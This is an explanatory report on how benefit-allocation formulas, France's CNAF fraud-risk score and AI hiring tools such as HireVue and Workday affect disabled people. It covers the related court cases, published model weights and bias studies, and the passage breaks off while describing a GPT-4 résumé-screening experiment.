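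Idaho's tool multiplied the answers by weights and added a constant, without using groups with fixed allowances. In July 2011 the state changed the weights, the variables and the constant, and many people's budgets fell, according to a summary of the appeal ruling on the legal research site midpage (2015).

As a hypothetical example, suppose the constant is $10,000, help with feeding adds $6,000 and help with toileting adds $4,000. A man who needs both gets $20,000. If the state lowers the constant to $9,000 and the feeding weight to $4,500, his budget falls by 12.5% to $17,500, even though he gives the same answers as last year and needs the same help.

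The letters Idaho sent in 2011 gave the new amount without an explanation. People who received them sued, and a judge ordered the state to restore the earlier level of services while the case went on. A federal appeals court upheld the order in 2015.

In March 2016 Judge B. Lynn Winmill ruled on the formula as well as the letters. *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*, an announcement by the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represented the plaintiffs, quotes the finding that the state "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights". Richard Eppink, a lawyer for the group, told his colleague Jay Stanley in a 2017 interview that the state had derived the formula's weights from past records, and had discarded about two-thirds of those records because they contained data entry errors or figures that made no sense.

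Discarding bad records is normal practice, but the remaining records may not represent everyone. Errors are probably more common in complicated files, which tend to belong to people with several disabilities. If so, the weights would fit simple cases best, and the people with the largest budgets would have had the least influence on the formula that set those budgets.

This ruling went further than those in Arkansas because it treated the quality of the formula as part of the legal question, so that a state that decides by formula must have some reason to believe the formula works.

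### The right to know why

US law treats a benefit that the state has already granted as a kind of property. The state can reduce it only after due process, which means telling the person why and giving them a chance to object. The Supreme Court established this principle for welfare payments in 1970, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*.

The Idaho court had rejected the state's proposed form of notice because, as Judge Winmill recalled in the *Summary judgment decision* (2016), it made it very difficult for people to work out why their budgets had fallen, so they could not effectively challenge the reduction. If the man in the example above received a letter with only the figure "$17,500", he would have no specific point to dispute. He needs to know that his answers are unchanged and that the state cut the constant by $1,000 and the feeding weight by $1,500. If his answers had changed instead, he would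 need to see which ones so that he could ask a carer or doctor to contradict them.

Three months later the court gave every applicant and participant, or their representative, the right to inspect and copy the state's past, present and future methods of setting budgets (*Partial Declaratory Judgment* (2016)). This access matters because only someone who can repeat the calculation can find an error like the one over cerebral palsy in Arkansas.

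Idaho later wanted to replace its assessment with the Supports Intensity Scale, a commercial tool whose publisher did not let Medicaid recipients see the manual. The state asked the court for permission to withhold the manual from them, and Magistrate Judge Candy Dale refused in 2023. The ACLU of Idaho quotes her as saying that denying people the manual throughout the process, and especially during appeals, "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process". Idaho had to get the publisher's consent to share the manual or find another tool. Publishers have a legitimate commercial reason to keep their manuals secret, but states don't have to buy from those that insist on it.

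### Australia's support-needs assessment

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for about 800,000 people. Staff of the NDIA, the agency that runs the scheme, currently draw up each plan item by item using medical reports. An independent review in 2023 called for simpler and more consistent assessments, and Parliament changed the law in 2024 to allow a new method. In September 2025 the government announced that it had licensed version 6 of a questionnaire called the Instrument for the Classification and Assessment of Support Needs (I-CAN), which the University of Melbourne and the Centre for Disability Studies developed.

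The NDIS aimed to begin new framework planning in the middle of 2026 with a small number of people. After a first consultation, the government delayed the start to 1 April 2027 to allow more time for feedback and testing, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *NDIS rules public consultation on new framework planning*. Adults will move over in stages until 31 December 2030.

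The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *New Framework Planning Rules* (2026), a consultation paper published in August, describes the assessment. An NDIA assessor holds a guided conversation based on a modified I-CAN, which covers 12 areas of life such as mobility, self-care and communication. The assessor records how much support the person needs in each area and how often. A second questionnaire asks about living arrangements and help from family and friends. For some needs, such as home modifications, epilepsy or a guide dog, the assessor may add one or more of 23 targeted assessments, most of which require a report from a health professional. Rules then translate the results into 18 categories of support.

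The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's fact sheet *New framework planning* lists five ways of setting funding under the Australian method. The Arkansas formula instead puts each person into one group that determines their whole allocation.

| Method | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Assessed hours multiplied by an hourly price | Help at home |
| Relative need | The assessment yields a level of need, and each level has a budget | Support coordination |
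| Quote or benchmark | An approved quote or a standard price | Wheelchairs, home modifications |
| Policy decision | Set funding levels | Behaviour support |
| Single level | Everyone eligible gets the same amount | Specialised driver training |

Help at home depends most directly on the assessment answers. If a man is found to need 20 hours a week at, say, $70 an hour, he gets $72,800 a year. The planned rules also subtract an amount for unpaid help, depending on how frequent and durable it is. If his sister's visits count as five hours a week, his budget falls by $18,200. A question about his sister may therefore matter more to him than any question about his own body, and he would need to know that before answering it.

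Support for going out is less settled. The fact sheet lists it under relative need, while the consultation paper proposes a default amount for everyone eligible, instead of an amount left to staff discretion. The department has said it will publish details of the calculations later in 2026, after more testing, along with draft rules. It closed the consultation on 14 October, so people commented on the budget method before the government had published the calculations.

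### What staff and the tribunal may change

The NDIA already uses software to draft plans, but its staff can amend the drafts. *NDIS plans will be computer-generated, with human involvement dramatically cut* (Lyons, 2025), a Guardian article, describes a November 2025 briefing where managers told staff how this will change. The delegate, the staff member who approves a plan, will be able to accept the assessment or ask for a new one, but not alter the resulting budget. One director told staff that the output was "not a recommendation". The agency's spokesperson replied that the system is not automated, since trained people carry out the assessments.

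Both descriptions are accurate. People will collect the answers and a person will sign the plan, but after the last answer nobody will have the power to raise the total if it is too low. Managers also told staff they would not have to consider independent medical evidence. The August consultation paper softens this for targeted assessments, most of which depend on such evidence.

Official accounts of appeals appear to conflict. In *Most NDIS participants will lose external avenue to appeal funding amounts*, Lyons (2025) reported that managers had cited legal advice that the Administrative Review Tribunal, which can now amend a plan itself, would only be able to send it back to the agency for another assessment. Executives then confirmed to a Senate committee that most people would lose any external appeal over their total funding (Lyons, 2025). A month later the Department of Health, Disability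 and Ageing wrote in *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning* (2026) that the tribunal's role "does not change".

The fact sheet also shows how the two accounts can both be true. The tribunal has the same powers as the delegate who made the original decision, and today those include choosing how much support is reasonable. Once the delegate can only check an assessment and apply the rules, the tribunal will be limited to the same. It may decide that the assessment missed something and arrange a replacement, which can come out higher, lower or the same. The right of appeal therefore remains but covers much less. A person who agrees with every answer on the form but finds that the money does not buy enough care will have little basis for an appeal.

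A law that Parliament passed on 19 August 2026 also limits requests for an early reassessment of a plan. Only the participant or a formal representative can now ask for one, and only after a significant and lasting change in the participant's needs or circumstances (NDIS, 2026). The agency has 90 days to decide whether to reassess. In that time, a person wrongly given five too few hours a week would lose about 64 hours of help.

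### Consistency, cost and speed

Governments have a reasonable case for formulas. Australia's Department of Health, Disability and Ageing argues that the country has no standard way to record what support people need, which leads to inconsistent decisions and more disputes. Two people with the same needs should not get different budgets because one had a more generous planner or could afford a better medical report.

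The number of appeals supports this complaint. Lyons reports that people brought 7,132 new cases to the tribunal against NDIA decisions in the year to June 2025, 76% more than the year before, and that the decision changed in 73% of them. That is more than 5,000 people, though under 1% of everyone in the scheme, and people with weak cases are less likely to appeal. The figures also support keeping someone outside the agency who can change the amount, since the agency's first decision was so often changed on appeal.

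A formula guarantees the same funding for the same answers, but two assessors may record different answers for the same person. De Liban told Lecher that people in Arkansas whose condition had not changed got very different scores when assessors came back. In Australia, managers at the briefing said an allied health background will be "highly desirable but not mandatory" for the first assessors. The Centre for Disability Studies, which accredits I-CAN assessors, normally requires them to be clinicians or have similar qualifications.

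Agencies could measure how much budgets vary between assessors by sending two assessors to the same few hundred people, a week apart. The Australian consultation paper calls the method "reliable and independently validated". Weisenberger (2026) disputes this in *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task*, citing an anonymous tip and an independent researcher's submission to the Senate. The autism organisation Amaze (2026) objected in March that nobody had yet tested the assessment for validity, accessibility or cultural safety with autistic people.

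The disability sector has used the I-CAN questionnaire for twenty years, which is some evidence for the NDIA's approach, but not enough. The government is modifying the questionnaire, so evidence about the original applies only in part. More important, clinicians used I-CAN to describe needs, and a study showing that it does this well would not show whether the rules that turn the description into dollars are sound. The NDIA is running mock assessments with volunteers to see whether the amounts suit their needs, which is the right kind of test. Its value will depend on whether the agency reports results for each kind of disability as well as the average.

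The argument that the system saves time is weaker. People may need fewer medical reports, which can take months to collect and be expensive. But anyone with complex needs will still need them for the targeted assessments, and a disputed budget now leads to another full or partial assessment, whereas a planner could once have corrected a line.

The government wants to slow the scheme's growth, and an NDIA executive told senators that modelling showed the new planning system would save money, according to CathNews. SBS News' *NDIS reforms set to become law* (2026) reports that the May 2026 budget forecast savings of $37.8 billion over four years from changes to the whole scheme, so the assessment accounts for only part of that. Limiting what a public scheme spends is a legitimate aim, but a method that only removed inconsistency would raise some budgets and lower others, leaving the total about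 the same. If the agency expects to save money, it expects to give people less on average or to spend less on running the system, and it should publish how much comes from each.

### A bad formula, a coding error or a hidden cut

A person who has lost hours may be the victim of three different faults, and each needs a different remedy.

| Fault | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The formula is wrong | A question about foot problems that misses an amputation | Compare the hours with an independent judgement of need |
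| The formula is right but the software applies it wrongly | Arkansas's errors over cerebral palsy and diabetes | Recalculate a sample of cases from the written rules |
| A spending cut looks like a measurement | A lower weight or constant for people whose answers are the same | Run the old and new formulas on the same answers |

Coding errors are the easiest to correct, because everyone agrees what the answer should have been. The agency fixes the program and owes people the hours they missed, although extra hours later can't make up for a month without baths. Coding errors are also the hardest for recipients to suspect, because the written policy looks fine. A bad formula takes longer to correct because experts have to agree on what people need, and even independent assessors who visit a sample of homes will disagree with one another.

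A formula can hide a cut without malfunctioning. Idaho may have lowered its weights in 2011 because the old ones overstated what people needed, or to save money. The people who received the letters could not tell which, because a number from an assessment looks like a fact about the person. By contrast, the NDIS's *Changes to support budgets from 1 October* (2026) announces that some support budgets will fall over the following 12 months. Those cuts may be harsh or unwise, but people know that the government made them and can hold ministers responsible, and they don't have to wonder whether they answered a question badly.

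The faults can also occur together, and a lawsuit may then remove only one of them. If Arkansas had corrected its two coding errors in 2016, its formula could still have cut care hours for people who had not got better.

### What a learned model would change

Idaho's tool already worked partly like a learned model, because the state took its weights from past records. A modern system would train on thousands of old assessments and the care that followed, find its own patterns, and use them to predict hours for each new person.

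One advantage of a model that predicts hours directly is that it doesn't sort people into groups, so the woman who dropped from 16 points to 15 might lose half an hour instead of twelve hours. A language model could also read an assessor's notes, and would probably take an amputated foot into account even if the form records no foot problems.

The training data are the main difficulty. Old records show what the agency gave people, which may be less than they needed. If people with intellectual disabilities seldom appealed and so got less than others, a model trained on those records would underestimate their needs. The model could match the old decisions almost perfectly and reproduce the unfairness that replacing planners was meant to fix. Training on measured outcomes, such as falls, hospital stays and hours that relatives had to cover, would be better, but agencies would have to collect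 that data first.

Errors would also be harder to find in a learned model. In Arkansas, someone could point to the part of the program that mishandled cerebral palsy. If a learned model underestimates the needs of people with a rare condition because its training data included too few of them, there is no faulty line of code to point to.

A large model would also make it harder to give the reasons that the Idaho court required. With a formula, a clerk can say that the constant fell by $1,000. With a large model, software can estimate how much each answer contributed, but the estimates are approximate and vary by method. Retraining the model would shift many people's budgets at once, as in July 2011, and could do so every year. An agency could limit these shifts by freezing each person's hours unless their answers change, but it would then have to explain why two similar people get different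 amounts.

From 10 December 2026, Australian law will require some disclosure about both kinds of system. Organisations must state in their privacy policies when they use personal information in computer programs that make, or substantially assist, decisions with significant effects on people. Barrett, in *AI in the NDIS*, points out that decisions about NDIS plans fit this description, but that the duty is only to disclose. That disclosure would not tell people why their care hours fell. The EU's AI Act puts heavier duties on public bodies that use AI to decide on benefits, but a formula written entirely by people may fall outside its definition of AI, even when it does the same harm.

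A learned model might do more good checking a formula than replacing it. It could search for people who get far fewer hours than others with similar notes, and pass their files to a nurse who can add hours. If the model flagged someone by mistake, the nurse would spend half an hour on an unnecessary review, but nobody's care would be cut. Agencies have so far shown more interest in using models to find claimants who may be getting too much.

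## France's fraud score for benefit claimants

Since 2010, France's family-benefits agency, the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF), has used a model to look for overpaid claimants. Its local offices pay family benefits, housing aid, minimum income and disability allowances to 13.8 million households, and every month the model gives each household a risk score between 0 and 1. The score influences whom the offices investigate, and an investigation can end in a demand for repayment. Unlike the care formulas in Arkansas and Australia, the score doesn't set what anyone receives.

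### From random audits to a ranked list

CNAF trains the model on audits of about 6,000 households a year, picked at random. The model predicts whether a file contains an overpayment that totals at least €600 and lasted at least six months, according to CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données entrantes » 2026* (2026). For the version used from late 2019 to the end of 2025, about 11% of the audited files contained one. Random selection is a strength, because a model trained on households CNAF already suspected would mostly reproduce those suspicions.

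The program uses logistic regression, which gives each recorded fact about a household a multiplier. The multipliers apply to odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not. The program starts from base odds, applies the multiplier for each fact, and converts the result into a score by dividing the odds by one plus the odds. Odds of 1 give a score of 0.5, and odds of 1.5 give a score of 0.6.

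The same fact therefore changes some households' scores much more than others'. If a recent house move doubles the odds, a score of 0.05 rises to just under 0.10, while a score of 0.50 rises to 0.67.

Inspectors in the local offices work from a list of files ranked by score, highest first. In 2024 the model led to 166,000 checks. Most were requests for documents, but the model also prompted 46% of the 91,000 checks that sworn inspectors made in person. Inspectors may arrive at a home unannounced, count the toothbrushes to estimate how many people live there, question neighbours and go through bank records, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine*.

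### What the released code showed

For years CNAF refused to publish the model, arguing that fraudsters could use the criteria to put together convincing files. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, and the collective Changer de Cap challenged the refusal before the commission that rules on access to official documents, and won. CNAF then released the code for older versions to La Quadrature du Net and to the newspaper *Le Monde*, which analysed it with Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom.

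La Quadrature du Net's *Scoring of welfare beneficiaries* lists low income, unemployment, receipt of the minimum income and high rent relative to income among the factors that raised a claimant's score. One of the strongest was working while receiving the *allocation aux adultes handicapés* (AAH), the disabled adults' allowance. The group also scored five imaginary families, each with two children. A well-off family scored far below a family on the minimum income or one with a disabled working parent. The group had to invent values for some thirty variables per family, and it presents the scores as indicative only.

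Lighthouse Reports and *Le Monde* tested the version used from 2014 to 2020, which had 33 variables. They took 0.6 as the approximate threshold for an investigation, because 89% of the people the model had flagged scored at least that much. Families with a stable income averaged 0.33, and people who worked and received a disability benefit averaged 0.66.

The journalists calculated these averages from possible scores rather than real claimants' scores. For each profile, they fixed a few facts, worked out the lowest and highest scores that the other variables allowed, and averaged over the range between them. Real households cluster in parts of that range, since a parent of teenagers, for example, is unlikely to be 22. An average of 0.66 shows that the weights disadvantage disabled workers, but it doesn't measure how many of them the offices investigated. CNAF did not release results by group,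 so the journalists could not compare how often the model wrongly flagged disabled and nondisabled people. In 2023 the agency's director, Nicolas Grivel, confirmed to *Le Monde* that CNAF had never audited any of its models for bias.

### How the allowance turns into a risk factor

Someone who takes a job while on the AAH has to declare earnings every quarter and can make a mistake each time. If random audits find more large overpayments among these claimants, the regression gives them a multiplier above 1, even if nobody at CNAF decided that disabled workers are suspicious. The multiplier applies to all these claimants, including those whose declarations have always been right.

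CNAF has since published the weights of the version that ran from late 2019 to 2025, in its *Modèle DMDE 2018*. The table gives the multipliers but not the base value, so the following example uses an illustrative one.

Suppose a woman's other circumstances give her odds of 0.3, or a score of 0.23. She lives alone (multiplier 1.2), last moved home between 14 and 50 months ago (1.6), drew the minimum income for between three and eight of the past 18 months (1.3), and has earnings between 6 and 15 times the minimum wage (1.4). These multipliers raise her odds to 1.05 and her score to 0.51, which is below the approximate threshold. The table's four entries for the AAH change her score as follows.

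| Status of the allowance | Published multiplier | Her score |
|---|---|---|
| No allowance | 1 | 0.51 |
| Payable, quarterly earnings | 0.5 | 0.34 |
| Payable, annual earnings | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| Suspended, quarterly earnings | 0.9 | 0.49 |
| Suspended, annual earnings | 1.6 | 0.63 |

CNAF's table probably swaps the labels for quarterly and annual declarations. Disabled people with jobs file quarterly. As labelled, the "payable, quarterly" group makes up 9.3% of all files and the "payable, annual" group 0.7%, which would mean that 93% of people drawing the allowance had jobs. These labels also contradict the campaigners, because they show quarterly declarations lowering the score. If the labels are swapped, claimants with jobs had a multiplier of 1.1 while the allowance was payable and 1.6 while it was suspended, and the much larger group without jobs had 0.5.

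On that reading, the model favoured most people on the AAH but penalised a minority who made up about 1.2% of all files, or roughly 165,000 households at today's numbers. A comparison of everyone on the allowance with everyone else would not have shown this penalty. It was milder than the one reported for the earlier version. Even in the group with the 1.6 multiplier, only 15.8% of audited files contained a large overpayment, which is what the model was meant to find.

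Removing the allowance from the model would not necessarily help the woman. The same table has a variable that counts certain administrative entries, including those an office makes when somebody moves from the minimum income to the AAH. Two or three such entries in 18 months multiply the odds by 2.1. If she had moved between the two benefits that recently, her score would be 0.69 even with the allowance left out. The variable also counts entries about old-age pensions, so it covers new pensioners as well as people the state has newly recognised as disabled. This proxy is hard to spot in a list of variables because its name does not refer to disability.

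La Quadrature du Net had foreseen a similar substitution in the older code. One variable, which counts quarterly events on a file, covers only a few benefits, including the AAH for people who work. According to the group, CNAF could remove the AAH from the score, keep that variable and still single out many of the same people.

### "The model looks for errors"

CNAF's first defence is that the model looks for mistakes rather than fraud, which requires intent. The agency says it also corrects mistakes that left claimants underpaid. Only 7% of the checks that the model triggered in 2024 ended in a finding of fraud, which partly supports this defence.

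But the design also took fraud into account. In a training manual obtained by *Le Monde*, CNAF justified the definition of a large overpayment partly by saying that it "covers 98% of fraudulent payments". In April 2026 CNAF presented the new model in the same press pack as the €508.8 million of fraud it had detected the year before.

The model predicts only overpayments, while one meant to correct mistakes in general would also look for households that receive too little. CNAF defends this by saying that 60% of overpayments remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 10% of underpayments. That is a sensible reason to focus on overpayments if the agency wants to recover as much money as possible with few inspectors, but this focus does less to help a disabled claimant who has been underpaid for a year and would have welcomed an inspection.

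The choice of target also largely determines who gets investigated. Overpayments are most common in benefits that depend on income and family circumstances and change every few months, and poorer people claim those benefits. La Quadrature du Net therefore regards arguments about individual variables as a distraction. This is a strong point, and CNAF partly concedes it by calling the use of economic circumstances unavoidable.

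Lighthouse Reports found that 35% of the households the model had flagged since 2019 had to repay something, compared with about 15% in a random survey from 2016 and 2017. The comparison is rough because the years differ. Doubling the success rate saves inspectors a great deal of time, but nearly two-thirds of the households the model flagged had nothing to repay.

### "A person takes the decision"

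The second defence is that the score is only advisory. CNAF explains in its January 2026 press pack, *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF*, that inspectors also consider other information, plan their rounds to save travel and may skip a file. It adds that fewer than 1% of its checks come from the model.

The figure for the model's share of all checks is correct but misleading, because 92% of the 31.5 million checks CNAF counted in 2024 were automatic comparisons with other agencies' records, which most claimants never notice. The model accounted for almost half of the in-person checks, which are the ones people fear.

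Inspectors also have less freedom than the description suggests. Because the list is ordered by score, they check almost all of the top 1% of files, according to November 2025 minutes from a working group of CNAF's ethics committee, quoted in La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026). That is 138,000 of 13.8 million households, not far below the number of checks the model triggered in a year. For these households, an inspector's judgement hardly affects whether a check takes place. It matters more afterwards, when the inspector decides whether there was a mistake and whether it was deliberate.

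The working group saw this weakness too. It called the human role in using the tool a central question and warned against underestimating public distrust of such models (CNAF, 2025). It also expected the agency to find it hard to avoid a debate about random checks.

### The case before the Conseil d'État

On 15 October 2024, fifteen organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the scoring. La Quadrature du Net led the group, which included APF France handicap, a national association of disabled people. Amnesty International's *France* (2024), a statement by another claimant, named disabled people first among those whom the system treats with suspicion. The claimants are formally challenging CNAF's refusal to withdraw the model, which they inferred when it did not answer their request.

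One of the claimants' two main arguments concerns Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect people. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a probability about a person can itself be such a decision. The claimants say CNAF's score is one because it largely determines who gets checked. CNAF replies that the only relevant decision is the official act of a person, but the working group's minutes make this harder to defend.

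The other argument is discrimination. French law, like Britain's, forbids unjustified indirect discrimination, and disability is a protected characteristic. Those bringing the case rely on a study by CNAF's own statisticians of who is over-represented in the top 5% of scores. CNAF has told the court that the study is not reliable enough to prove discrimination. The study does have one gap. Inspectors check fewer than 2% of households on the basis of their scores, and the mix of people in that group may differ from the mix in the top 5%. But the study covered all benefit claimants in 2024, so sampling error cannot explain its results.

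The Défenseur des droits, France's public ombudsman for rights and discrimination, gave the court an opinion in October 2025 that supported the charge of discrimination, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). Ten more organisations joined the case the following January, bringing the total to 25. The Syndicat des avocats de France, a lawyers' union among the claimants, reported in *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026) that the written exchanges were due to close at the end of that month and that a hearing was expected in the spring.

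CNAF replaced the model while the court was considering the case. On 15 January 2026 it published the code of the new version, which was already in use that month. The claimants responded on 30 January by asking the court to annul the refusal from 1 January 2026 if it would not annul it from the start, arguing that the new model also discriminates.

### The model in use since January 2026

The new version is also a logistic regression, trained on 12,000 random audits that cover October 2021 to March 2023. It consists of two models, one with 17 variables for the months before France began to fill in parts of claimants' income declarations automatically, and one with 11 variables for the months since. The 11-variable model will be the only one left by March 2027.

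CNAF excluded nationality, sex, address, past checks and records of how often people contact their office. The old version used several of these, and multiplied the odds by 1.6 for claimants from outside the EU. CNAF judged that it could justify using the disability allowances, but dropped them after testing because they did not pass the statistical selection (CNAF). A future version could bring them back. In 2026 the lawyers' union still named the AAH among the factors that raise a score, but that describes the earlier versions.

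Other variables can still raise a disabled worker's score. In the newer of the two models, benefits averaging between €200 and €1,400 a month, a total that presumably includes the AAH, multiply the odds by 1.8. A monthly bonus of between €150 and €250 for low-paid work doubles them again, so someone with both has 3.6 times the odds of a claimant with smaller benefits and no bonus. This is weak evidence of a penalty on disability, because nondisabled workers with the same amounts get the same score and 58% of audited files fall into the €200 to €1,400 band.

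Households that receive the allowance for a disabled child are over-represented in the top 5% of scores under both the old and new models, according to La Quadrature du Net, citing CNAF's study. This is the clearest remaining sign of a disparity linked to disability. The new model has no variable for having a disabled child, so other facts about these families must be raising their scores. In their filing, the claimants treat this as discrimination against poor people rather than disabled people, and they do not list AAH recipients among the over-represented groups.

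Having a guardian manage the file works in the opposite direction and multiplies the odds by 0.3, because the guardian helps with the declarations. Only 6% of these files contained a large overpayment, compared with 18% overall. Files with guardians may differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that CNAF could prevent many errors by helping more claimants with the forms, which would also spare them an inspection.

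CNAF plans to measure whether people on disability benefits are over-represented in the checks its offices carry out. That is only a partial test of fairness, since a group may be over-represented because it makes more mistakes. CNAF could also use its random audits to look only at people whose files were correct, and compare how often the model would have flagged disabled people and everyone else. The rate for disabled workers would be unstable, because 12,000 audits would include only about 140 of them if they still make up about 1.2% of files.

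### A British test for wrongful selection

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has made a comparison of this kind for one of its own models. The model selects applications for staff to review for possible fraud when people ask for universal credit advances, which are early payments of the main working-age benefit. In February 2024 the department analysed whether the model wrongly selected some groups more often than others. It later released the analysis under freedom of information law, and the *Guardian* reported in December 2024 that the analysis had found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality.

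The released version did not show whether disabled people fared better or worse than others. Officials argued, as CNAF once had, that such details would help fraudsters. Like CNAF, the department also said that a member of staff always takes the final decision. Its analysis measured something that CNAF has not published, but disabled claimants in Britain still can't learn from it whether the model is more likely to flag them by mistake. In France, by contrast, anyone can look up the multipliers and work out what each fact adds to a score.

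## Automated interviews and résumé ranking in hiring

Job applicants usually know less about how software scores them than French benefit claimants do, because employers and their suppliers seldom publish a formula. Companies such as HireVue and Workday sell tools built for hiring. These belong to the second route, decision tools, because applicants bear the consequences of errors in software the employer bought. Recruiters also paste résumés into general chatbots such as ChatGPT and ask for a ranking, which turns a general-purpose product into a decision tool, often without anyone having tested it for hiring.

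### From a recorded answer to a score

In an automated video interview, the applicant sits alone in front of a camera while software presents a question, allows a set time to prepare and records the answer. In its *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) against HireVue and one of its customers, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) describes how software can then score the answer. A speech recogniser turns the recording into text, a language model interprets the text, and a third program uses that interpretation to score the answer against the competencies the employer wants. The employer receives a report and can pass feedback on to the applicant.

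A mistake by the recogniser affects every later step. Suppose an applicant, asked about a colleague who keeps arriving late, answers "I'd ask what was wrong before I warned her." If the transcript reads "I'd ask what was long before I worn her", a program that searches for signs of tact will find few. The applicant can't correct the transcript unless she sees it. In a 2024 study cited by the ACLU, Robin Zhao and colleagues found that recognisers got half the words wrong on average when deaf and hard-of-hearing people spoke.

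HireVue used to analyse applicants' faces as well, but announced in January 2021 that it had stopped. It still analyses their words, and that analysis depends on the transcript. Recruiters can also watch the recordings, and may mark down a blind or autistic applicant for not making eye contact.

Other companies test applicants' ability to read faces. In October 2026 the ACLU (2026) asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria Corporation, whose Emotify test has applicants match facial expressions to emotions. The ACLU argues that the test closely resembles clinical tests for autism and may screen out autistic people who could do the job.

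### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

On 19 March 2025, the ACLU, the legal group Public Justice (2025) and others filed the HireVue complaint on behalf of D.K., a deaf Pawnee woman who speaks English with a deaf accent. They filed it with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). D.K. had worked tax seasons since late 2019 for Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax. By her account, she earned a bonus every year, and from 2021 she answered questions from a team of about 400.

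In spring 2024 D.K. applied for a manager's job with her own manager's encouragement. Intuit sent her a HireVue interview, although she had warned its accessibility team about the system the year before. She asked for a human captioner because some spoken instructions and questions had no subtitles. According to the complaint, Intuit answered that she could turn on subtitles in the software, but she found no such option. She used Google Chrome's automatic captions instead, which made more mistakes when the interviewer used complicated words. Intuit rejected her in August. An email in September advised her to give more concise answers and to "practice active listening".

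Intuit denies the allegations and says it offers reasonable accommodations to all applicants. HireVue says Intuit did not use an AI-backed assessment in this hiring process, according to *When AI Discriminates Against Disabled Applicants*, an article from the employers' association ASE.

If HireVue is right, the argument about faulty transcripts fails. D.K. has only indirect evidence that software scored her, namely the generic wording of the email and its return address, and a person who had watched the recording could have given the same advice. The allegation about captions is stronger because an employer that leaves a deaf applicant guessing at the questions may be liable under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) whether a person or software scores the answers.

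The clearest account of software misjudging D.K. comes from her earlier work at Intuit, where a program compared what staff told customers with a script. She scored badly, though customers rated her highly, and she and her manager concluded that the program was misrecognizing her speech. Intuit kept using the program and moved her from phone calls to text chat.

No outcome had become public by early December 2026. The EEOC keeps charges confidential, so the silence doesn't indicate how the case is going.

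### What job seekers reported

Silverman and colleagues also asked the AI users they surveyed about job tests. Among those who had applied for work in the previous two years, 42% (197 people, about 136 of them disabled) had taken an automated test or interview, with no difference by disability. The question included ordinary multiple-choice tests on a computer, the most common format, so 42% is not the share who faced AI.

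| Problem | Disabled test-takers | Nondisabled test-takers |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time | 14 (10.4%) | 3 (4.9%) |
| Had to change something on their computer | 10 (7.4%) | 1 (1.7%) |
| Any other trouble | 21 (15.4%) | 3 (4.9%) |

These counts are small. If both groups had been equally likely to have other trouble, the nondisabled group would have had three or fewer of the 24 cases only about 3% of the time. The difference is probably real, but it could plausibly be anywhere from half a percentage point to 18 points. For lack of time, chance alone would produce a gap at least as wide as the one observed about one time in six. The 21 people also had different disabilities, so the survey can't provide separate rates for blind or autistic applicants. It also leaves out anyone who gave up before finishing a test.

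One blind participant described a speaking test that warned sternly against having other applications open, so they closed their screen reader and paid a friend to click the buttons. Another had to reason from pictures and asked ChatGPT what they showed, but its descriptions kept changing. A physically disabled participant had to submit a video with a 270-degree view of their face. They could not hold the phone or turn their head to the right, so they needed a caregiver to film it.

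An adjustment would solve many of these problems, but applicants have to ask for it, which means revealing a disability before anyone has considered their application. D.K. asked for captions but was afraid to ask Intuit to waive the interview because she thought asking would hurt her chances.

Some applicants try to guess what hiring software looks for. *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (Imteyaz, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews from 2024 with 17 people. One pasted job advertisements into a word-counting program to find out which words to repeat in a cover letter. Another asked ChatGPT which keywords it would look for. They had never seen the filters, so the interviews are evidence of what applicants believe and do, not of how the filters work. One participant, who avoided AI altogether, worried that software would reject everyone who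 answered "no" to a question about driving, which is a proxy for blindness when the job involves no driving.

### Employment gaps in *Mobley v. Workday*

The disability claims in *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, also centre on proxies. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software. According to HR Dive, the plaintiffs allege that its tools take account of employment gaps, medical leave and patterns that suggest treatment and recovery, all of which often go with illnesses such as cancer and asthma. A model could then mark down someone who had spent a year in chemotherapy, even if it had no record of the cancer.

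On 22 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin largely upheld the claims under the ADA and California's own discrimination law, according to GPA's *[US] Judge denies Workday’s application to dismiss hiring bias allegations*. The surviving claims include the one about employment gaps, ASE notes. *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*, by the law firm Maynard Nexsen, explains that the court had already accepted that Workday could count as the agent of the employers that use its software. Applicants can therefore sue the supplier directly, which matters when the same software has screened them for many employers.

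The court has not yet decided whether the tools penalise employment gaps. On 10 November 2026, Workday filed its opposition to nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. In the filing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday argues that two different companies built the three features in dispute and that each customer sets them up separately.

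Disabled applicants may be the hardest group to keep together as a legal class, because depression, asthma and cancer affect a résumé differently and software may penalise one and not another. Workday has also asked the judge to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who joined the age claim. The hearing on that request is set for 9 March 2027 (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

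### GPT-4 and the disability awards

Outsiders can run experiments on a chatbot more easily than on Workday's software. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024) describes a test at the University of Washington that used the CV of one of the team, a disabled computer science student. One version left out everything connected with disability. Six enhanced versions added a leadership award (as a finalist), a $2,000 scholarship, a place on a student panel and membership of a student organisation. These four items named either a particular disability or just "disability", depending on the version.

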